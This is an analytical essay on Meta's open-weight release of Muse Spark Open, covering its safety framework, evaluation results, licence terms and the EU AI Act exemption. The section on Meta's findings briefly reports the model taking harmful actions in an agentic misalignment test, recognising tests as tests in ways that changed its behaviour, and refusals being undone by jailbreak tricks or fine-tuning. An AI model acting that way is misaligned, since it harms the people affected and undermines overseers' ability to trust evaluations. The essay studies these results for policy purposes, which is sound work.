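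In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75 per cent of the exercises in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and tests it on realistic attacks. This first screen is sensitive, because a model that succeeds on only 13 per cent of independent attempts has about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

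As an example of what it would accept in biology, Meta says a high-risk model with safeguards should refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 per cent when testers use known tricks to get past its refusals. The second figure is low, since a model could answer 60 per cent of those requests unsafely and still pass. Meta says it may set stricter requirements where the form of deployment adds risk, but it gives no separate figure for open weights.

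### Why open weights are harder to clear

Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Those standards are harder to meet for an open model because attackers can do more with it. When Meta tests a closed model's safeguards, it assumes that attackers can only send prompts. For an open model, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Before publishing a model's weights, Meta is supposed to give the model extra training in dangerous subjects to estimate how dangerous others could make it.

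Publishing the weights also removes some of the safeguards. Meta filters a model's training data, trains the model to behave safely, and adds guardrails to its products. The guardrails run on Meta's servers, so they don't protect downloaded copies. Filtering should be the hardest safeguard to undo, because an attacker would have to teach the model whatever Meta left out.

Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and the company's director of alignment and risk assign the rating, and either of them can approve a launch. Wang also runs the organisation that builds the models, so he has reasons to want them released.

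Zuckerberg offered a check on this in August. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. The board will be guarding against dangers that Zuckerberg considers secondary, since he said in the same interview that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

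The timing of the board's review matters most for open models. If the board finds a problem after launch, Meta can withdraw a closed model, but with an open one it can only apply the lesson to later releases. Meta did not mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open, so the board's role in that decision is unclear.

### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's 158-page *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, almost three weeks after the launch. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on practical laboratory problems in biology. Meta could not rule out that a version without safeguards would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model high risk in that area. It lowered the rating to moderate for the model with safeguards.

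The cyber rating was moderate from the start, largely because Muse Spark was worse at hacking than its competitors. It solved 65.4 per cent of the exercises in Cybench on the first attempt, compared with 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in the harder CyScenarioBench.

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate, although Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time in a test called Agentic Misalignment. Meta's framework gives 50 per cent as an example of the highest rate it would accept. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined, which makes good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. Meta found signs that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations,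 none of them about dangerous capabilities.

The report supports Wang's judgement in one important way. Monitoring helped bring the biological risk down to moderate by letting Meta detect people who repeatedly tried to misuse the model and follow suspicious activity over long periods. The 98 per cent refusal rate on BioTIER also came from the deployed system with its guardrails, not from the model alone. Muse Spark would have lost these protections if Meta had released it openly.

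But Meta did not test whether Muse Spark was safe to publish. It left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help skilled groups develop new kinds of biological weapon, and said it would do one when a future deployment called for it. These choices were reasonable for a closed launch, but unless Meta ran other tests that it did not report, Wang was drawing a conclusion about open release from tests designed for a closed one.

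Some of the results also weaken the case for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta compared the model with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that normally hold attackers back, such as producing a weapon or planning its use. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model's answers might have helped an attacker, judged by expert-written marking schemes. Meta excluded some tasks for Model C because the model refused them.

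| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological threats | 16 | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Operational execution | 13 | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

Anyone could already download Model A, which Meta describes as close to the best open model of the time, and by this measure it was about as dangerous as Muse Spark. It was two tasks behind on chemical threats and one ahead on biological ones. The evidence is thin because there were only 44 tasks, the experts sometimes disagreed about how to mark them, and the models worked without tools.

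### The October clearance

Meta gave much less detail when it cleared Muse Spark Open. In its announcement, Meta wrote that it had given the model extra safety post-training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". For detailed results, it referred readers to the model card, a summary that accompanies the weights. It promised a full evaluation report "soon".

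Meta also wrote that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It had used almost the same sentence in April about the original Muse Spark, which Wang considered unsuitable for opening, so readers can learn little from it about whether a model is safe to publish. They would learn much more from how Meta rated Muse Spark 1.2 before adding safeguards and how often the model still refused dangerous requests after someone had tried to train the refusals away, but the announcement includes neither result.

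Meta also published the full report after releasing the model in April, and its framework allows this because it promises reports only "in a timely manner". Meta also published an evaluation report of more than 100 pages for Muse Spark 1.1. But the order matters more for an open model. If outside experts had found a serious flaw in the model by reading the April report, Meta could have fixed it on its servers. With Muse Spark Open, people would already have copies of the model by the time experts could read the full report.

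Meta's first open Muse model, Glimmer, had been an easier case. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates it moderate or lower in all three areas. The ratings for cyber and loss of control are "inferred", presumably from tests of other models. Inferring ratings is reasonable for a small model that Meta distilled from a stronger one. It would be much harder to justify for Muse Spark Open, which was close to the best model Meta had sold in August.

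### What changed between spring and October

Muse Spark 1.2 did not become safer by becoming weaker, since it was better than the original at coding and long agentic tasks. Those skills also help with hacking, and the moderate cyber rating in April was based on weak hacking ability. Muse Spark 1.2 probably also knew at least as much biology as the original, unless Meta had filtered its training data more strictly.

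A change in the thresholds could explain the different decisions, but the April revision does not, because it was already in place when Wang ruled out opening Muse Spark. By October Meta was citing a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had changed the thresholds along with the name. If it had relaxed them, a model that failed in spring could have passed in autumn without any improvement.

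Meta's explanation is the extra safety training. This is plausible, and the model's lower score on one coding test suggests that the training may have had a real effect. However, the April results for some of the most dangerous tasks came from a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training, and they contributed to the high rating. An attacker could produce something similar by stripping the safety training from a published model. To reach the moderate level as an open model, Muse Spark 1.2 therefore had to have safeguards that would survive such an attempt or lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

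A third possibility is that Meta judged Muse Spark Open against the open models already available. Since April, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 had both surpassed it on general ability, so releasing it would no longer give the public a more capable model than they could already download. But Model A was already close to Muse Spark on the dangerous tasks in April, and Meta still kept Muse Spark closed. If a similar open model had been reason enough, Meta could have released Muse Spark then.

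Meta's written rules from April also give little basis for this comparison. Meta considers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could achieve with existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its cyber scenarios similarly compare an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI. By that baseline, Kimi K3 does not make Muse Spark Open any less dangerous. However, Meta does compare each model with similar ones from other developers, and the decision-makers may give that comparison weight.

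The most likely safety difference is the added safeguards, because Meta named them and the framework requires them. Judging how good they are requires the fuller results. Nine weeks before announcing that 1.2 had passed, Meta promised to open it, so the company must have expected to find a way for it to pass.

### The case for releasing a trailing model

The comparison with other open models may not fit Meta's April rules, but it is still a good argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with available tools. Someone who wanted an open model for an attack in October could download GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3. Withholding Muse Spark Open's weights would not have stopped that person, but it would have taken an option away from hospitals or law firms that needed a capable model on their own machines and did not want a Chinese one.

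The delay before open models catch up with closed ones strengthens the safety argument for keeping a model closed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the best open models reach a given level of hacking ability about half a year after the best closed ones. During those months, software companies can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model that nobody monitors. Meta's framework could extend this advantage. If a model is very good at finding flaws, Meta will consider giving it first to defenders, such as major software providers and open-source projects.

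Meta held Muse Spark 1.2 back for only 71 days, but defenders had a longer head start because stronger closed models were already available when it launched. The 71 days could also have helped, because the developer of a closed model can watch how people try to misuse it and train against those attempts before publishing the weights.

Defenders also have to use the time. A hospital that takes a year to update its software gains little from a six-month lead. *Beyond the binary*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, supports openness where people can manage the risks, and calls for governments to pair it with investment in public readiness. It warns that without the ability to monitor and respond to misuse, "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety".

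The lead is also much less useful in biology, where defences take far longer to prepare. Biology was the area where Meta rated Muse Spark high risk, so an estimate about cybersecurity does not address the company's main concern.

Marginal risk would not lead to Wang's October rule either, because his rule concerns Meta's strongest models, whereas marginal risk depends on the strongest models that anyone has published. If Meta moved far ahead of everyone else, its second-best model could be more dangerous than anything available, and Wang's rule would not clearly keep it closed. Instead, within weeks, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Intelligence Index than Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, both of which Meta has kept closed. If the index were a good guide to danger, marginal risk would no longer be a reason to withhold either model.

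### Why a small added risk may still matter

The index is a poor guide to danger, however, because a model can be weaker on average but better at the one thing an attacker needs. In Meta's tests, for example, Muse Spark Open beat stronger Chinese models at using outside tools. Meta would have to run tests of dangerous tasks, like those in its April report, to find out whether that would help an attacker.

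A developer also cannot undo an open release that turns out to be a mistake. Researchers may find a dangerous ability months after release, or someone may build tools that make the model much more capable than it was in testing. Further training can weaken the safety training of a published model. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to wait, even if its best estimate of the added risk is small.

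Marginal risk has another problem when many developers rely on it. Suppose ten of them release models in turn, each two points better than the last. Together they add twenty points to what people could already download, but each release looks harmless compared with the one before it, and nobody has to ask whether the final model is safe. One reckless developer can also raise the baseline, and all the careful ones can then claim that their own models make no difference.

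This objection applies only partly to Muse Spark Open. The model's general ability was below that of the best open models when Meta published it, so it did not raise the level for the next developer to match. If Meta only ever published weaker models, it would avoid the ratchet altogether, but it would never have the best open model, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's wish for American open models to win. And if other developers keep raising the baseline, such a rule would eventually let Meta publish a model at any level of danger.

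### Amodei's alternative

On 27 July 2026, during the dispute over Chinese models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a standard that would not change in response to competitors. Critics were accusing Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the weights. But he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.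 Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei disagrees most with the claim that wide access helps defenders, which appears in the letter that Meta and other companies signed in July. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. He does not claim to know how large the danger is, and wants tests to determine that and whether a developer can make a particular open model safe enough.

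This is more convincing than treating all open models alike, but tests can't settle how much danger is acceptable, and Meta's own experts disagreed about how to mark answers on weapons tasks. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too. If it refused, American developers would face a limit that their Chinese competitors did not, and people could still download the Chinese models.

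Critics of Anthropic see a self-interested motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Closed laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. The exemption for weaker models partly addresses this criticism because it spares the small developers least able to pay for testing, but it would be less help to a company that wanted to publish a model near the frontier.

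Amodei's proposal is closer to Meta's framework than the public dispute suggests. Both call for testing open and closed models for much the same dangers before release, and allow an open release if the risk is low enough. The largest difference is that Meta sets its own thresholds, runs most of its own tests and can revise the rules between models. Muse Spark Open might well have passed under a mandatory system with outside testers, but Wang would not have made the final decision.

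## The licence and the European Union's open-source exemption

Meta published Muse Glimmer under a standard software licence but wrote a new one, the Muse Model License, for Muse Spark Open. The new licence limits who can make money from the model. The licence also matters in Europe because the EU's AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation. Constantin argues that Meta's split between open and closed models is the one this exemption "is built around".

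### What the licence requires

Meta says the licence has "limited commercial terms", which "allow many developers to use the model for free". Riley says developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software, and Lambert confirms that companies may use it internally for research and applications. On Hugging Face, Meta requires people to accept the terms before they can download the files.

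Anyone who builds a product on the model has to label the product. Riley gives the wording as "Built with Muse Spark Open" and Lambert as "Built with Muse". Meta required a similar label for Llama, and Moonshot has tried one for Kimi, but Lambert says almost no one complies.

Users also have to follow an acceptable use policy, which bans military and critical infrastructure uses. Lambert thinks this alone makes the model "extremely not open-source", because a strict open-source licence can't exclude any purpose. The ban may also affect hospitals, which many governments count as critical infrastructure. A hospital would need to check how Meta defines the term before using the model for anything its patients depend on.

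The broadest condition extends all the other terms to the model's outputs and derivatives, according to Lambert. This is easy to apply to a modified copy of the model, and Unsloth lists its compressed version under the same Muse Model License. It is harder to apply to outputs. Suppose a company has Muse Spark Open write 100,000 programming exercises with solutions, then trains a small model on them. The small model contains none of Meta's weights, but the company might still have to label it and ban military use. Lambert considers it legally unclear whether developers can safely use the model to generate training material (synthetic data).

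In his August essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation by arguing that people can learn from whatever they can observe. If Lambert is right about outputs, Meta attaches conditions to what others learn from its own open model, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

### The $20 million threshold

Lambert and Riley disagree about who needs a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert says any company needs one if it deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business. Riley says the requirement applies only to companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months.

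A bank with revenue of $30 million a month that used the model in its customer service would need an agreement only under Lambert's version. A hosting company with revenue of $30 million a year would need one only under Riley's, because it would fall below Lambert's threshold of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year.

Riley's version is more likely to be right on both points, because he specifies the kind of business and the accounting period, while Lambert gives only a one-line summary. It also fits the purpose Lambert himself gives for such clauses, which is to set up revenue-sharing with companies that resell access to a model. A bank doesn't resell access, so there would be no resale revenue for Meta to share. The monthly figure may come from Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which set a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue but asked companies above it only for a label.

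Lambert and Riley both describe the threshold in terms of a company's revenue, and neither limits it to income from the model. A large cloud company that earned only $50,000 from hosting Muse Spark Open would therefore still need an agreement.

### How Meta's licences have changed

Meta granted Llama 3.2 users a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, as long as they displayed "Built with Llama". The Llama 3 licence also had a user threshold, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly active users to get Meta's approval, according to the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas.

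| | Llama 3 models | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Llama Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Companies that sell hosted access and have over $20 million in annual revenue |
| Label on products | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | No | Yes |

The two thresholds affect different companies. Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users applied to only a few of the world's largest technology companies, most of which compete with Meta. All other companies, including every specialist hosting company, could sell access to Llama without paying Meta. The Muse threshold leaves Meta's largest rivals free to use the model internally but applies to hosting companies of modest size.

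This follows from Meta starting to sell access. With Llama 3, the main risk was that a rival platform would build on Meta's work, but by October 2026 hosting companies were competitors too. Glimmer needed no such protection because Meta did not sell it.

### Hosting income and the risk to adoption

The day after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five companies hosting the model: Baseten, Fireworks, Modal, Nebius and Together. All five charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) reports that Meta had charged the same prices for Muse Spark 1.2 since August.

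The matching prices are only weak evidence of a revenue share. Companies that host an identical model usually compete on price, and two of the five hosts were serving copies compressed to 4 bits per weight, which are cheaper to run. Agreements with Meta may have left the hosts little room to undercut it, but the hosts may also have copied Meta's price for the first day because customers already knew it.

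The case for the threshold is that Meta paid to train the model, and hosting companies could otherwise keep all the income from selling it. If Meta took 20 per cent, for example, it would earn $0.42 on a job that cost the customer $2.10, without supplying any computing. That income would give Meta a reason to publish more and better models. Lambert notes that other prominent developers of open models have adopted such terms.

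He still considers the licence "an unnecessary strategic risk" for a laboratory trying to win developers back. The licence is complex and no court has ruled on it, though he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Licences have not determined which models people adopt so far, but he thinks this could change.

Lambert is more persuasive about the terms on outputs than about the threshold. The revenue share affects a small number of hosting companies, which can negotiate. The terms on outputs affect anyone who wants to train another model on the model's outputs, and these developers are the most likely to build lasting projects on it. A start-up may take the risk, but a large company's lawyers may tell it to use a model with a standard licence. Meta could drop the terms on outputs and still collect its share from the hosts.

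### What Article 53 requires and what it waives

The AI Act places four duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Article 53 requires them to:

- keep technical documentation about how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
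- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for website owners who refuse to let others mine their content;
- publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's form.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two requirements. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. As Constantin notes, they must also publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The reasoning is that outsiders can learn from these much of what the documentation would have contained.

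The weights don't show which books or websites the developer used, so the duties on copyright and training data apply to every model. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the closed Muse Spark, gives an idea of how much Meta discloses. It lists public posts from Facebook and Instagram, users' conversations with the model and data from third parties. In the part of the form for the main websites it crawled, Meta refers readers to a general page about its crawlers.

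The waiver doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Publishing a model's weights makes it more transparent but no less dangerous, so the Act applies all the duties to these models whatever their licence. Their developers must also test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

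These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Constantin puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover, which would be about $6 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but did not propose changing the open-source exemption. In October 2026, Constantin still described the exemption and its limit in the same way.

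Three days before the release of Muse Spark Open, she wrote that Meta's decision about Muse Wonder's weights would determine its obligations under the Act. Her own account of the law makes this doubtful. A frontier model very probably carries systemic risk, in which case Meta would have to provide the same documentation whether or not it published the weights.

### Whether the Muse licence counts as free and open-source

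In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said a licence can qualify for the exemption even if it requires users to credit the developer and to pass the model on under similar terms. The licence may also restrict uses that pose a serious risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. Meta's label should therefore be acceptable, and the company could defend at least part of its acceptable use policy on safety grounds.

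The revenue threshold is a much bigger problem. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it limits use once a product passes a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The first example matches the 700-million-user clause in Llama's licence almost exactly. The second covers Meta's requirement that larger companies get a separate agreement to sell hosted access. The Commission also excludes models that developers monetise by letting some people use them for free and charging for larger-scale use.

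Meta could reply that a revenue threshold isn't a user threshold, and that almost everyone who downloads the model can use it for free. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Meta says the terms allow "many developers" to use the model for free, which implies that some can't. The Commission would also enforce the Act, so Meta would have to persuade it to abandon its published reading.

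Muse Spark Open's licence almost certainly disqualifies it from the European Union's open-source exemption, regardless of how powerful the model is. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence easily meets the exemption's licensing requirement.

### The line at 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications). The Act uses this count as a rough measure of capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

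For each token in training, the model uses every active weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again. This gives six operations per active weight per token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so training takes about 252 billion operations per token. At that rate, training would reach 10^25 operations after 39.7 trillion tokens. This calculation excludes the model's other 774 billion parameters. A model that used all 816 billion for every token would reach 10^25 operations after about 2 trillion tokens.

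| Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| 30 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% |
| 40 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | 101% |
| 60 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 151% |

Meta has not announced how many tokens it used for Muse Spark Open. The closest public figures are in its summary for the closed Muse Spark, which lists "more than 10 trillion" tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. These add up to more than 30 trillion, but Meta describes all three as a dataset of "multimodal content", so it may have counted some material more than once. The figures are also only minimums, and the original Muse Spark may have had a different base model from version 1.2.

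There are several reasons to think that the real total is above the threshold. Developers often train on their best data more than once, and each pass adds to the count. If Meta used 30 trillion tokens, repeating a third of them would have been enough to cross the threshold. It had already trained Llama 4 Scout, a much smaller model, on about 40 trillion tokens by 2025. The Commission also counts computing used to generate training data and to improve the model after the main training run, and Meta sampled many coding sessions to train version 1.2. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, so generating 10 trillion tokens in such sessions would add another 8 per cent of the threshold.

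However, Meta has claimed a more than tenfold gain in training efficiency since Llama 4 Maverick. A developer that efficient can build a strong model without exceeding the computing threshold, so Muse Spark Open's scores don't show how much computing was used to train it. The model probably did exceed the threshold, but it could plausibly have been somewhat below it.

The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as carrying systemic risk because of what it can do. Meta's April safety report would be relevant, since in it Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, but the report would make this difficult for Meta.

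The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, Muse Spark Open would almost certainly fall below it, because reaching it would take nearly 400 trillion training tokens. Meta would still have to change the licence to claim the exemption.

### Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

The Commission also offers developers a voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to meet their duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk. A developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was on the wrong path. In its July 2026 summary for Muse Spark, Meta again answered "No" when asked whether it had signed.

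Refusing to sign the code doesn't excuse Meta from the Act. Meta has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more questions. If Meta wanted less paperwork in Europe, signing would have been more direct than redesigning its model releases. But Kaplan had complained that the code went beyond the Act, so Meta may have thought that signing would add to its work.

### Whether the exemption can explain the split

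Constantin is right about the law in general. A developer can avoid some documentation by opening small models under a free licence, but not by opening a frontier model. Meta's August releases fit this pattern. Glimmer probably qualifies for the exemption because it has a free licence and, with 30 billion parameters, would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Muse Spark 1.2 does not qualify because it is closed.

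Muse Spark Open, released in October, doesn't qualify for the exemption because of its licence, and probably also because of the computing used to train it. Meta could easily have met the licence requirement by using Apache 2.0, as it had done two months earlier. It instead chose terms that protect its hosting income, which suggests it valued that income more than the exemption.

The exemption would also have saved Meta very little work. PyTorch notes that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta sells as a closed model. Under the Commission's guidelines, later versions that a developer makes from one main training run generally count as the same model. Even if the Commission treated the open version separately, Meta would already have written most of the documentation for its related closed models. Meta also voluntarily gives developers much of the same information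 to encourage them to use the model.

European law has affected Meta's releases before. Meta's terms for Llama 4, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, withhold the rights to its multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU, though they could still use other companies' products that contained the models. Meta responded to European rules by excluding European developers, and lost users there, rather than trying to qualify for the exemption. Neither Riley nor Lambert mentions a similar exclusion in the Muse licence.

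The EU's rules for models with systemic risk offer a better legal explanation for keeping Muse Wonder closed than the one Constantin gives. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Meta could comply if the model were closed, but not if people had already downloaded it. It would also struggle to track serious incidents involving copies it can't monitor. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Meta not to publish its most powerful models in Europe.

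That advice would apply to Muse Spark Open too if the model is over the line, yet Meta published it. The advice would also be a reason to exclude Europe from a release, as Meta did with Llama 4, but it wouldn't require Meta to withhold the weights elsewhere. Wang did not include European law among the reasons he gave on 15 October for his rule.

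## How other developers divide open and closed models

Several companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, publish a weaker model and keep the stronger one closed. Google's and OpenAI's open models are much further behind their closed ones than Meta's is. Moonshot and Amazon publish the weights of their best models even though they also sell access to them.

### What each company opens

The table compares six developers. The gaps for Meta, Google and OpenAI are in points on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, using scores from October 2026. The Alibaba row covers its 2025 Qwen3 family.

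| Developer | Flagship | Flagship's weights | Open model | How far it trails the flagship | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Muse Spark Open | 17 points | Muse Model License; larger hosts need an agreement |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Gemma 4 31B | At least 27 points | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | gpt-oss-120b | At least 27 points | Apache 2.0 |
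| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Closed | Qwen3-235B | Under a quarter of the size | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open after 12 days | The flagship | No gap | Custom, apparently with revenue sharing |
| Amazon | Ergo | Open at launch | The flagship | No gap | Custom; larger hosts need an agreement |

The figures for Google and OpenAI are minimums. The best American open model before Muse Spark Open scored 26, so neither company's open models can have scored higher. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

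Google designs Gemma for people's own computers and phones, and the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. Muse Glimmer fits the same pattern. Meta went further than Google when it published Muse Spark Open, which is close to a model Meta had recently sold as its best.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. It said the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a closed model it had launched four months earlier. Two days after releasing them, it launched GPT-5. Meta's timing was similar in October, when it released Muse Spark Open three days after Muse Wonder.

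Alibaba released open Qwen3 models in many sizes but offered Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, only through its own services. This split is like Meta's, except that Alibaba used a standard licence for its open models.

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison. It released them on time, after 12 days, compared with 71 for Muse Spark 1.2. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls the model the company's flagship and gives its size as 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which about 104 billion are active.

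Moonshot also approached safety differently, cutting hacking material from the model's training data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This is a sensible precaution for an open model, but it doesn't address biological risks, Meta's main concern with the original Muse Spark.

Amazon published Ergo on 1 December and put it on sale the same day through Bedrock, its service for renting models. Ergo's licence has nearly the same revenue clause that Riley describes in Meta's. Companies that host Ergo for others need a contract with Amazon if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). But Amazon doesn't require a label on products or have a rule about training other models on Ergo's outputs. Lambert thinks Meta's terms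 on these two points could hold Muse Spark Open back.

When any of the six companies calls a model open, it means that the model's weights are available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the formal definition of open source.

### How Raschka turns scores into months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones, and the best American open model was about six months behind (Raschka, 2026).

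He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which, unlike the Intelligence Index, keeps one scale over time. For each open model, he finds the first day the public could use a closed model with an equal or higher score. The lag is the number of days since then.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights and 93 days before Raschka's calculation. Ergo scores 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368.

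| Open model | Days behind when its weights came out | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo | 175 | 177 |

By this measure, Moonshot's latest model was slightly closer to the frontier on release than Llama 3.1 405B. Ergo was more than twice as far behind as the Llama model. American developers therefore published much better models in 2026 than in 2024 but fell further behind their closed competitors.

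The method also gives a rough minimum for Muse Spark Open's lag behind closed models. Closed models had reached Kimi K3's level in April, 95 days before K3's weights came out. Muse Spark Open scored lower than K3 on the Intelligence Index. If the Progress Index ranks the two in the same order, closed models had passed Muse Spark Open's level by April, about six months before Meta published the model.

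A lag in days is easier to grasp than a gap in points, but it can change for odd reasons. The closed frontier rises only when a company launches a better model, so if Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1, Raschka would have compared it with a later model and found a shorter lag. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model, but open models may take a different amount of time to reach today's closed frontier. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

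Other estimates are mostly longer than three months. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to new work, since developers can't train on those tests.

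Amazon's private tests suggest that open models are weakest on very long tasks. The tests, reported in its announcement of Ergo (Amazon, 2026), use tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of the training data. On the longest tasks, Ergo succeeded 20.5 per cent of the time, Kimi K3.1 Pro 13.1 per cent and Muse Spark Open 1.2 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for Fable 5.2. The choice of tasks may favour Amazon's model, but that can't explain why Ergo did so much worse than Fable. Someone who needs an agent to work unsupervised for many hours would notice a gap of much more than six months.

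### Why companies publish what they could sell

One explanation is that companies release models openly when they are behind and couldn't charge much for them. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, has explained Chinese developers' openness this way. Such a developer gives up little income by publishing its weights and gains users and a reputation.

The explanation depends on customers paying a large premium for the best model and little for the rest. Lambert describes such a market in his newsletter, Interconnects. He still pays for the most intelligent closed model because each new one makes more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls steeply.

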